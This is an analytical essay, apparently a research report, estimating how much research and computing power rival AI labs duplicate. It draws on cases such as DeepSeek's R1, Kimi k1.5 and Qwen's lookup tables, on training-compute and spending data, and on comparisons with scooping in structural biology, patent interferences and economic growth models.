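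DeepSeek's method and MoBA both divide the earlier text into blocks, estimate which blocks matter most for the current token, and read only those in detail. DeepSeek's method also always includes the most recent words and gives the model compressed summaries of all the earlier text. MoBA is simpler and lets a model switch back to full attention. Neither team reported how much its research cost.

Two days is too short to develop and test such a method, so neither team could have copied the other's paper. But they may have drawn on the same public research. Others had already published ways to make attention sparse, and the mixture-of-experts design, which gave MoBA its name, was already well known.

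The dates also show only when the teams published. A lab with a finished paper has good reason to post it as soon as a rival posts something similar, so one team may have had its method working many months before the other. The work would still count as duplication if the later team hadn't heard about the earlier team's method.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem before answering, and that results improved with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, each with a paper explaining its method.

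DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, which attempted problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. A program rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, the team gave R1-Zero no human-written examples of reasoning. During training, it learned to check its work and try other strategies, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team began training the final model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on examples.

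Moonshot also rewarded correct final answers. Like DeepSeek, it did not use the more complicated techniques of searching through many possible lines of reasoning or having a second model grade each step. It used a different learning algorithm from DeepSeek's and trained on images as well as text.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both knew that OpenAI had succeeded and roughly what kind of training it had used, so they made prompted discoveries. Neither could have copied the other's paper, because the two came out together. But Moonshot knew that DeepSeek was close, because DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November without explaining how it worked. A discovery can therefore be prompted by one lab's work and nearly independent of another's.

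OpenAI has not published its method in detail, so it is unclear how much of its research the two companies repeated. If OpenAI used much the same method, both companies spent money rediscovering something it already had. They may instead have found a simpler way to get similar results, in which case much of their work was new.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped other labs build their own reasoning models. The undated personal post *model capabilities and four minute mile* gives the rush of reasoning models after o1 as the standard example of fast following. It attributes the clustering of frontier models to competitive pressure, similar ideas and similar resources. But those conditions could have led several labs to reasoning models at about the same time even if OpenAI had announced nothing.

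DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reasoning stage cost about 5% as much as the base model. These training figures exclude salaries and the cost of the experiments needed to find the training method, which a lab saves when it can read a rival's paper.

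Some of R1's ability could have come from distillation, but DeepSeek denies that its success depended on training on rivals' outputs.

### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and neither solved the sixth problem. Contest officials graded Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medalists graded OpenAI's.

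Both labs knew the goal was within reach because Google DeepMind's systems had achieved a silver-medal score a year earlier. Those systems worked mostly in a formal language that a computer can check, so working in ordinary language was new. Neither lab could have built its system in response to the other's announcement.

Matching scores are much weaker evidence of duplication than matching methods. Both labs described their training only in general terms and published no costs, so outsiders can't tell whether they made the same discoveries or reached the same score by different routes. Their shared failure on the sixth problem is little evidence of a common method, because nearly all the human contestants failed to solve it too.

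### Lookup tables for phrases

Most language models store a list of numbers for each token in a table and look up that row when the token appears. N-gram embeddings add rows for short sequences of tokens, so "New York City" can have its own row. *The COUNT* (2026) explains that each lookup reads only one row even when the table is enormous, so a developer can add a lot of stored knowledge with very little extra computation.

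In January 2026, DeepSeek published a version called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. The team presented it as part of a revival of n-grams, which date back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, and explained how it differed from other recent versions. Engram looks up phrases in deeper layers of the network, and the team compared it with mixture-of-experts models that used the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation.

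Seven months later, Alibaba's Qwen team described its use of the idea in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The team openly took its method for finding rows in the table from papers published in 2022 and 2025. It also adopted DeepSeek's gate, which controls how much the retrieved information influences the model. This copying was useful because Qwen did not have to invent these parts again.

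Qwen still tested the main design choices itself, with 300 tokens of training data for each active parameter, or 300 billion tokens for a test model with a billion active parameters. Some of those tests may have repeated DeepSeek's, but Qwen had to find out what worked in its own models. A lab that adopts a published method doesn't have to invent it, but may still have to run some of the experiments itself.

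Some of the other groups may have worked in parallel. Qwen cites three papers on n-gram embeddings from 2026 alone, each with a different lead author, but the citations don't show which of those teams knew about one another during the research.

### A count of simultaneous discoveries

A few well-known cases can't show how common duplication is. Huang (2026) came closest to a systematic count in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searching 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

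Huang used a method from *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025). The method summarizes the later research that builds on each paper as a list of numbers. If two papers report the same discovery, later researchers should use them in similar ways, so their lists should be nearly identical. Huang looked for such pairs within each year and then narrowed them down.

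| Requirement added at each step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Very similar later research | 483,809 |
| No shared authors | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers in an identified topic | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. One proposed explanation is that AI researchers post their papers online long before a conference, so a team usually hears about a rival's result in time to cite it.

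The method probably misses most of the cases that matter here. Huang counts a pair as confirmed only if neither paper cites the other and at least a fifth of the papers that cite the less-cited one also cite the other. The speculative decoding papers would fail this test because they cite each other. A team that learns of a rival's result when its own work is nearly done will add a citation, but it has already spent the money. Kim and colleagues developed their method partly because simultaneous discoverers sometimes cite each other, and an older measure then failed to recognize their work as breakthroughs.

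The test also passes pairs that have little to do with each other. Of the 162 candidate pairs, 115 passed, although only four were on the same topic. Judging by their titles, the two papers in the one confirmed pair on a shared topic do not describe the same discovery. One is about how robots judge whether objects fit, and the other is a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands.

Requiring three citations removes more than 99.9% of the pairs. Huang had good reason to require them, since the computer had matched many unrelated papers that hardly anyone cited. But a paper that repeats a discovery is especially likely to attract few citations when everyone already knows the first paper. The count therefore does not give even a rough estimate of the share of conference papers that are duplicates, and it excludes the labs' unpublished work.

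Other researchers have the impression that repeats are common. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field has grown so large that people are bound to study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. Its example is GoogLeNet and VGG, two image recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel. The paper also doesn't estimate how often this happens.

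### Repeats that nobody sees

Outsiders notice a repeat only if both labs succeed and both publish. If two labs run the same tests and get the same results, and each publishes a given success independently of the other, then:

Visible matches = repeated tests × success rate × (publication rate)²

Labs can duplicate very different amounts of research and still publish the same number of matching discoveries. Suppose that two labs have run 90 of the same tests, that 10% of the ideas work, and that each lab publishes half of its successes. Outsiders would see only about two discoveries published by both labs. They would also see about two if the labs had run just nine of the same tests and all nine ideas had worked.

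Secrecy reduces the number of matching discoveries that become public. If each lab published 20% of its successes instead of half, the expected number of public matches would fall from 2.3 to 0.4, even if the labs had repeated just as many tests. A decline in public matches since 2023 could therefore mean that labs were duplicating less or only that they were publishing less.

Labs developing reasoning models may have duplicated one another's failed experiments. DeepSeek reported that it had tried searching through lines of reasoning and grading each step, and that neither worked well enough. Moonshot showed that it could succeed without these techniques, but not how many failed tests came first. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had already ruled out the same techniques, DeepSeek would have spent money repeating their failures, and only people inside those labs would know.

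Even academic work often goes unpublished. Huang found that 71% of 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected never reappeared on a preprint site or in another indexed publication. Some of those teams may have given up because someone else had published first, but nobody has counted them.

Lists of famous cases can also make duplication look more common than it is, because people remember striking coincidences. The position paper on negative results cites an estimate that researchers were posting more than 4,000 machine learning papers a month in 2023. With that many papers, a few such coincidences would occur even if most teams were doing different work.

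### Records that would give a rate

An auditor who checked whether the labs' bets are independent could use the same records to measure duplication. That would take the following from each lab, for the same period:

- experiment logs, with the date, the question, the setup and the result, including failures
- the computing time and staff time spent on each experiment
- notes on abandoned projects and the reasons for dropping them
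- messages or meeting notes that show when staff first heard of a rival's result

The auditor could randomly sample experiments from the labs' combined logs and check whether another lab had already run each one. If 40% of 200 sampled experiments were duplicates, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Weighting each experiment by its cost would give the share of spending that went on repeats. The auditor could use the messages to distinguish independent discoveries from prompted ones, at least where staff had written down what they knew.

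Deciding when two experiments are the same would be the hardest part. Software could suggest likely matches for people to check. *More of the same?* (2026) searches scientific papers for passages that resemble earlier papers and checks whether the later paper cites the earlier one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores whether two documents share a problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Auditors could adapt either method to internal write-ups, but would need to distinguish accidental repeats from deliberate attempts to confirm a result.

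Rival labs may not want to share records of their failures, even with an auditor sworn to secrecy. Alphabet could start without them by comparing the records of Google Research and DeepMind, which it presumably has because it owned both while they worked separately. The comparison would show how often two strong AI teams repeated each other's work when they had little commercial reason to hide it from each other.

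## Computing power spent on separate frontier training runs

Outsiders can roughly count a lab's large training runs, unlike its failed experiments, because a run that costs tens of millions of dollars usually leads to a product announcement. Epoch AI tracks models that took at least 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) to train. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

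### Models trained at the scale of GPT-4

The first model of this size was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from twelve developers. OpenAI trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and Zhipu AI trained two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one each. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also this large.

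The 33 models may represent slightly fewer separate runs, because some probably share a base model. Epoch AI presumes, for example, that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The models are also not all substitutes for one another, since three generate video and the largest run used 46 times as much computing power as the smallest.

Between May and August 2024, seven developers each released a general-purpose model of roughly the same size. This narrower group gives a better idea of how much computing power labs spend on similar models.

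| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | July 2024 | 2.1 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | August 2024 | 3.6 |

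Together the seven runs used about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly six times as much as the largest run alone. The total is rough because Epoch inferred the computing power used for four of the models at least partly from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for converting operations into money:

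Cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilization × 3600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. At 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the seven runs would have taken about 200 million chip-hours and cost about $400 million. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu use for utilization and price, the cost would be between $260 million and $1.2 billion.

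In February 2025, six months after the last of these models, xAI released Grok-3. Epoch estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice as much as all seven put together.

A similar table can't be made for today's models. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models on its list, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models use extra computing power when they answer questions, so their scores are a poor guide to how much computing power their training used. Developers have published no training figures for the closed models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

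Estimates for the same model can conflict. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilization, that would be 0.9 × 10^26 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the true figure could be several times the listed one.

### How labs divide their computing power

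Labs use computing power to serve customers, run experiments and train the models they release. OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-documented case. Epoch used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors to estimate that the company spent about $6.8 billion on computing power that year. About $1.8 billion of this went to serving customers and $5 billion to research and development (R&D). Final training runs for released models cost only about $480 million, roughly 10% of the R&D figure and 7% of the total.

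The $5 billion figure is uncertain. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They also spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. If the period was three years, OpenAI spent about $6 billion on R&D computing, and final runs made up 8% of that.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Both companies disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table also includes later figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

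| Company and period | R&D computing | Final runs as a share of R&D computing | Serving customers as a share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | No estimate | About half |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | No estimate |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | No estimate |
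| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | No estimate | At most 27% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the experiments used to develop those models.

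MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments by copying the leaders, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

All these shares measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations. Chips often sit idle during research while staff debug a failed job or prepare the next test. If OpenAI's other R&D used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would make up about 18% of the operations instead of 10%.

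Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing does not separate these three. Spending is rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

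### Why experiments matter more than final runs

The share of R&D computing used for final training runs limits how much labs could save by training one model instead of five. Suppose each of five labs has an R&D computing budget of 100 units and uses 10 of them on a final run. Dropping four of the runs would save 40 of the combined 500 units, or 8%.

The other 450 goes to everything else. In the earlier five-lab model, the duplicated share was 18% when the labs' findings overlapped little and 45% when they overlapped more. If the same shares of this computing power went to repeated work, the labs would waste 81 in the first case and about 200 in the second. Even 81 is twice the loss from the four extra final runs.

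In general, let N be the number of labs, s the share of R&D computing that each spends on its final run, and d the share of the rest that repeats another lab's work. Repeats outside the final runs waste more than the extra final runs if:

d > (N − 1) × s / [N × (1 − s)]

With five labs, the threshold is about 9% if s = 10% and about 23% if s is MiniMax's 22.6%. The threshold is also higher if much of the other computing power isn't used for experiments. Labs use some of it to generate training data and some to train models they never release. If s = 10% and only half of the other computing power goes to experiments, about 18% of those experiments would have to be repeats for them to waste as much as the final runs.

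Serving customers involves little duplication, since answering a question takes computing power whichever lab's model does it. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, so final training runs may have used only about 5%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of that year. If both figures are right, OpenAI's final training runs used less than 1% of the world total.

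### Five runs pooled into one

The labs could also spend the same total on final runs but train a single model. Five equal runs would then become one run five times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs grows roughly 5x a year, so a run of that size would happen about a year earlier than it otherwise would. Epoch's list of large models fits this rate. It shows a 22-fold increase over the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok-3, or 5x a year.

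For N equal runs and a yearly growth factor of G:

Head start in years = ln(N) / ln(G)

By pooling their computing power, two labs would gain about five months and ten labs about 17. The head start is larger when growth is slower. If the computing power in frontier runs only doubled each year, pooling five runs would give a head start of 2.3 years.

This is a one-time gain. If the pooled run then grew 5x a year, as the separate runs had, it would stay a year ahead.

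A year's growth in computing power also accounts for only part of a year's progress in AI, because software improves too. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, software became about three times as efficient each year. Combined with 5x growth in computing power, that increases effective computing power about 15x a year, so a fivefold increase would be worth about seven months of progress. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, five times the training compute raises a benchmark score of 50% to about 63%.

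Real labs differ in size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five of them were using in December 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Together, the five were using about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If each lab put the same fraction of its chips into final runs, pooling them would put the largest run about nine months ahead, rather than a year.

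### Why the real loss is smaller

Even nine months is too high an estimate of how much separate runs delay the field, because a single large model would not do everything the separate models do. Some customers want the most capable model, while others want one that is cheap and fast. A model five times as expensive to train would probably also cost more to run, so labs would still need smaller models for everyday work.

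Each lab also learns from its own run which design choices work at full size and what goes wrong over months of training, and it uses this in the next model. Five runs with different recipes test five combinations of choices, while a pooled run tests only one and leaves no other model of that generation to fall back on if it goes badly. Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs may already prefer proven recipes because a failed gamble costs more in a larger run. A run five times as large would give its managers even more reason to be cautious.

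Combining several labs' training runs into one would also pose engineering problems. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so a broken chip or a slow connection can hold up all the others. If GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 chips, combining five such runs would take 200,000 to 500,000. Those chips would be in different data centers and might be of different kinds. Anthropic alone has built its systems around Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. The labs could avoid some of these problems by using fewer chips for longer, but that would use up part of the head start.

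Labs do not always want a larger run, either. OpenAI's R&D computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch believes the final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch explains that a larger run would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a product. OpenAI also still had to work out how to use more computing power well in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Extra chips from a rival would not have solved either problem.

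Finally, as in the patent races, part of the money might not be there without the rivalry.

### Methods that show their value only at large scale

Experiments use so much computing power partly because small ones can give misleading results. A new training method might make a model slightly worse when a lab tests it with a thousandth of the final run's computing power, make no difference at a hundredth, and help at a tenth. A lab that ran only the smallest test would reject it. The transformer is a milder case, since it helps small models less than large ones.

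A method that looks good in small tests may do nothing in a large model, and discovering this during the final training run is expensive. Labs therefore carry out what Epoch calls "derisking runs" first. Denain and Wu point out that frontier companies have many plausible directions to explore and must spend heavily to find out which work at scale.

Secrecy makes the labs repeat these tests even when the ideas are public. Suppose an academic group publishes a method that works well in small models. Whether it works at scale is the most expensive thing to learn about it, and the group can't afford a large test, so five labs read the paper and each runs one. If the method fails, none of them has much reason to say so, and a sixth lab that reads the paper next year will run the test again. If it works, the labs may use it without telling anyone.

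Suppose five labs each test the same ten methods, and each test uses a tenth of the computing power of a final training run. Each lab's tests would then use as much computing power as one final run, for a total of five. If the labs shared their results, they would need only one set of tests and would save the equivalent of four final runs. They would save the same amount by training one final model together instead of five separately.

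If tests at a thousandth of the size were good enough, all fifty together would use only a twentieth of the computing power of one final run, and repeating them would hardly matter. The loss depends on how often the results of small tests fail to hold at full size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models, which suggests that small tests are often reliable. But new designs are harder to judge from small tests than familiar ones, because labs have already seen larger versions of the familiar ones.

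Some repeated tests are also worth running, because a lab may need to check that a published method works in its own models, as Qwen did with DeepSeek's lookup tables. Sharing results would let labs skip methods that failed everywhere and run fewer tests of those that worked, but they would still need to run some large tests.

Repeating large experiments would become a bigger problem if AI systems took over research and computing power for experiments then limited their speed.

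### Separate products and shared models

Defenders of separate runs can say that independent products require them, and that five similar models are no more wasteful than five similar cars. A lab that trains its own model decides what data goes into it, how it behaves and when the next version comes out. Customers can switch if one company raises its prices or its model gets worse, and a serious flaw in one model does not affect every AI product on the market.

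Companies can copy a trained model, whereas a carmaker has to build each car separately, so independent products do not always need independent training runs. Microsoft, for example, licenses OpenAI's models for its own products, such as the assistant Copilot, and pays to run them for its customers.

Companies that share a base model can still make it behave differently through post-training. For the reasoning models OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025, Epoch assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much computing power as the base model. Suppose a base model takes 100 units of computing power to train, and each of five companies then uses 30 units on its own post-training. The companies use 650 units in total if each trains its own base model, compared with 250 if they share one.

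Sharing a base model saves a smaller share of computing power as post-training grows. If post-training used as much computing power at each company as the base model, sharing would reduce the total from 1,000 to 600. Final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing power, so even the larger saving would be a small part of what the labs use.

A company that licenses its base model also relies on a competitor for the next version and inherits flaws that post-training may not remove. A company that builds on an open-weight model avoids the risk that a supplier will cut off access to the current version, but it starts several months behind the best closed models. A lab that hopes to lead the field is unlikely to accept either arrangement, so shared models are more realistic for companies that mainly want a good product.

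Rivals are more willing to share chips. SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and its deal with Anthropic is worth up to $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI can't train another version of Grok on chips that SpaceX rents to a rival, so deals like this can shift computing power into fewer, larger runs without any agreement to share models. The Anthropic deal may not have this effect, because Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, and it could use the rented chips to serve them.

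## What duplication has cost in other fields

Economists and sociologists have tried to measure duplicated research in science, patents and the whole economy. Their estimates range from 0.02% of US patent applications to 39% of all innovations, mostly because the studies counted very different things.

### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, reports their conclusion that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. Merton later assembled 264 cases. *Resistance to the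 Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds that enough investigators must also have turned their attention to the problem.

The people on these lists may not have made the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas named five men, including Jouffroy and Fulton, whose supporters claimed the steamboat exclusively for them. Jouffroy ran his boat in France in 1783, more than twenty years before Fulton's began carrying passengers in New York. Both men built a steamboat, but perhaps only Fulton's could make money. Lists that define inventions more broadly will contain more matches.

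A match is more convincing evidence of duplication when it is very specific. Mathematicians in Japan and Europe separately found the Bernoulli numbers, a particular sequence of fractions, and a general trend in mathematics can hardly explain that. The AI cases also vary in specificity. "Reasoning model" is as broad a label as "steamboat", while the acceptance rule in speculative decoding is as specific as a sequence of numbers.

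Even a perfect list of discoveries that more than one person made independently would not show how common such duplication is, and neither do the well-known AI cases. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research on this question, that measuring the rate would require a survey of all discoveries, including those that only one person made.

### How often a rival publishes first

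In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever published their results before they could, which scientists now call being "scooped." 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates that if the average respondent was halfway through their project, a project had about a 2.5% chance of being scooped.

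Painter and colleagues used a different method in evolutionary medicine, looking for technical words that were new to the field and that later papers kept using. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may have shared authors, so Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more plausible here too.

The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, shortly after submitting a paper about it. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure while both entries are hidden, neither can have copied the other's.

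Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the data, or about 5%. The projects that lost, about 2.5% of the total, repeated a structure that another team had already finished.

This count covers only teams that had finished their work. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had done their experiments but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost at the last moment. They used some of that time to add more structures and to study what the protein does, and they often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Part of their project therefore no longer duplicated the winner's. An AI lab could build on a rival's method in the same way, but only if the rival published it.

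Structural biologists greatly overestimate both the risk of being scooped and its effect on citations. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. The actual figure was 3%. They also expected the loser of a race to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, but the actual difference was 21%. If AI researchers misjudge their rivals as badly, their impressions of how close other labs are will be a poor guide to how much research is duplicated.

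Structural biology resembles AI in that experiments are expensive and their results are easy to imitate. Hill and Stein report that historians attribute the field's unusual secrecy to these two conditions. But the secrecy normally ends within months, when the structure becomes public. Structural biologists can also choose among thousands of proteins, whereas a handful of frontier labs all want to improve much the same kind of model.

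### Repeating work that a rival rushed

Scientists sometimes repeat work even after it has been published. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein estimate that between 13% and 40% of the structures biologists solved by X-ray crystallography, the field's main method, were new versions of structures already in the archive. The estimate depends on how strictly one defines a new version.

Hill and Stein blame the race to publish. Suppose a biologist could produce a sharp structure in a year or a blurrier one in six months. If she fears that a rival will publish first, she publishes the blurry one. Anyone who wants the sharp version must then start almost from scratch, with new crystals and new measurements. The two projects together take a year and a half, when one careful team could have produced the sharp structure in a year.

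The data fit this account. Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began to predict how many citations it would attract. Proteins near the top of this predicted ranking were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among government-funded groups whose main task was to fill gaps in the archive and who cared less about publishing first.

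If each structure costs about $120,000, biologists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these improvements since 1971. Other cost assumptions widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Hill and Stein suggest that racing may account for roughly 13% to 40% of spending in the field.

That share is very large, but not all of it was strictly duplication. The later teams usually knew about the first structure and produced better ones. Together, their versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. Some teams also saved effort by starting from the earlier structure, in which case the cost estimate is too high. Much of the money therefore went on correcting hurried work, and only some of it went on repeating results the field already had.

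An AI lab can often rerun a rushed experiment with the same code and data, which is easier than growing new crystals, but it still pays for the computing time twice. A lab that knows only that its rival's method worked, and not how carefully the rival tested it, may also have to repeat the tests.

Racing may also save time. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein told some structural biologists that an imagined project was likely to have competitors and told others that it was not. Those who expected competition planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of quality checks. Researchers in other fields responded similarly, but all of these answers were about what researchers would do, not what they had done.

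### Two inventors, one patent

Until 2013, a US patent went to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first.

Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 patent interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously assumes that every decision involved a real case of simultaneous invention. He compares them with about 6.3 million successful patent applications from roughly the same period and gets a simultaneous invention rate of 0.02%.

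This figure is almost certainly far too low as a measure of duplicated research. It includes only pairs in which both inventors finished and applied for a patent. It leaves out companies that abandoned a project on seeing a rival's patent and companies that kept their inventions secret. Most duplicated work at AI labs would be missing from such a count for the same reasons.

Rejected patent applications give a higher number. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners used about 14% of patents issued between 1999 and 2007 to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates that inventors fully reinvented at most 8% of patented inventions over a decade. He puts little weight on the number because some of the later applicants were probably copying, while other inventors checked the records first and never began.

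In 2000 the US patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues found that the change led to 5% to 15% fewer new applications that overlapped with pending ones. Publication might prevent more duplication in AI, because patents are hard to search and AI researchers probably read their rivals' papers more closely than inventors read patent applications.

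Patents can also make duplicated work less valuable to the company that does it, because a firm that comes second to a patented invention may not be able to use its own work. By contrast, an AI lab that rediscovers a rival's secret can start using it in its next model immediately, so it has less reason to check whether someone else has already done the work, or to stop if it suspects that someone has.

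### What happens when rivals can't see each other's work

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to scientists on the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found, as Clancy recounts, that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. We would expect the opposite if secrecy caused duplication in a simple way, because scientists cut off from one another would repeat each other's work more.

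Mathematics split in a similar way during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in the United States who might be able to help. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Isolation can therefore lead researchers to different questions as well as to the same answers. This supports the idea that secrecy makes the labs' bets more independent. But AI labs are less isolated from each other than German and British scientists were in 1916. They hire each other's staff, use each other's products and sell to the same customers. Each lab knows roughly which problems its rivals are working on but little about what they have found, and that combination probably leads to the most duplication.

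Drug companies often announce when they have stopped a clinical trial, and the economist Joshua Krieger found that other developers learn from this news. A company that sees a rival's drug fail can drop a similar one before paying for the next trial. AI labs rarely announce failed experiments, so they get much less of this benefit, even though a large test of a training method can also be very expensive.

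The public consortium sequencing the human genome posted its data online as it went, while Celera, a company that entered the race in 1998, kept its own data under tighter control. Celera could combine the public data with its own, but the consortium could not rely on Celera's and had to keep sequencing. The consortium brought its schedule forward after Celera appeared, and the two announced their drafts together in June 2000. Open-weight AI developers are in much the same position as the consortium, since closed labs can use their findings and give little back.

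### A growth model in which 39% of innovation is wasted

The largest estimate comes from a model of the whole US economy. In *Essays on Simultaneous Innovation and Macroeconomics* (2018), Gabrovski imagines many firms that each choose one research project from a limited pool. No firm can see what the others have chosen, so by chance some projects attract several firms and others attract none. Every firm succeeds, but only one per project gets the patent.

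Let m be the average number of firms per project. Then:

Share of projects that nobody tries = e^(−m)

Share of innovations that are wasted = 1 − (1 − e^(−m)) / m

The second formula is the five-lab model's formula for the duplicated share, applied to a very large number of labs. In that model, labs made each finding within reach an average of 1.5 times.

Gabrovski sets m, the average number of attempts per project, at 1.09. At that value, 39% of attempts are wasted and 34% of projects go untried. An earlier version of the paper, *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2017), estimates the waste at 1.22% of GDP.

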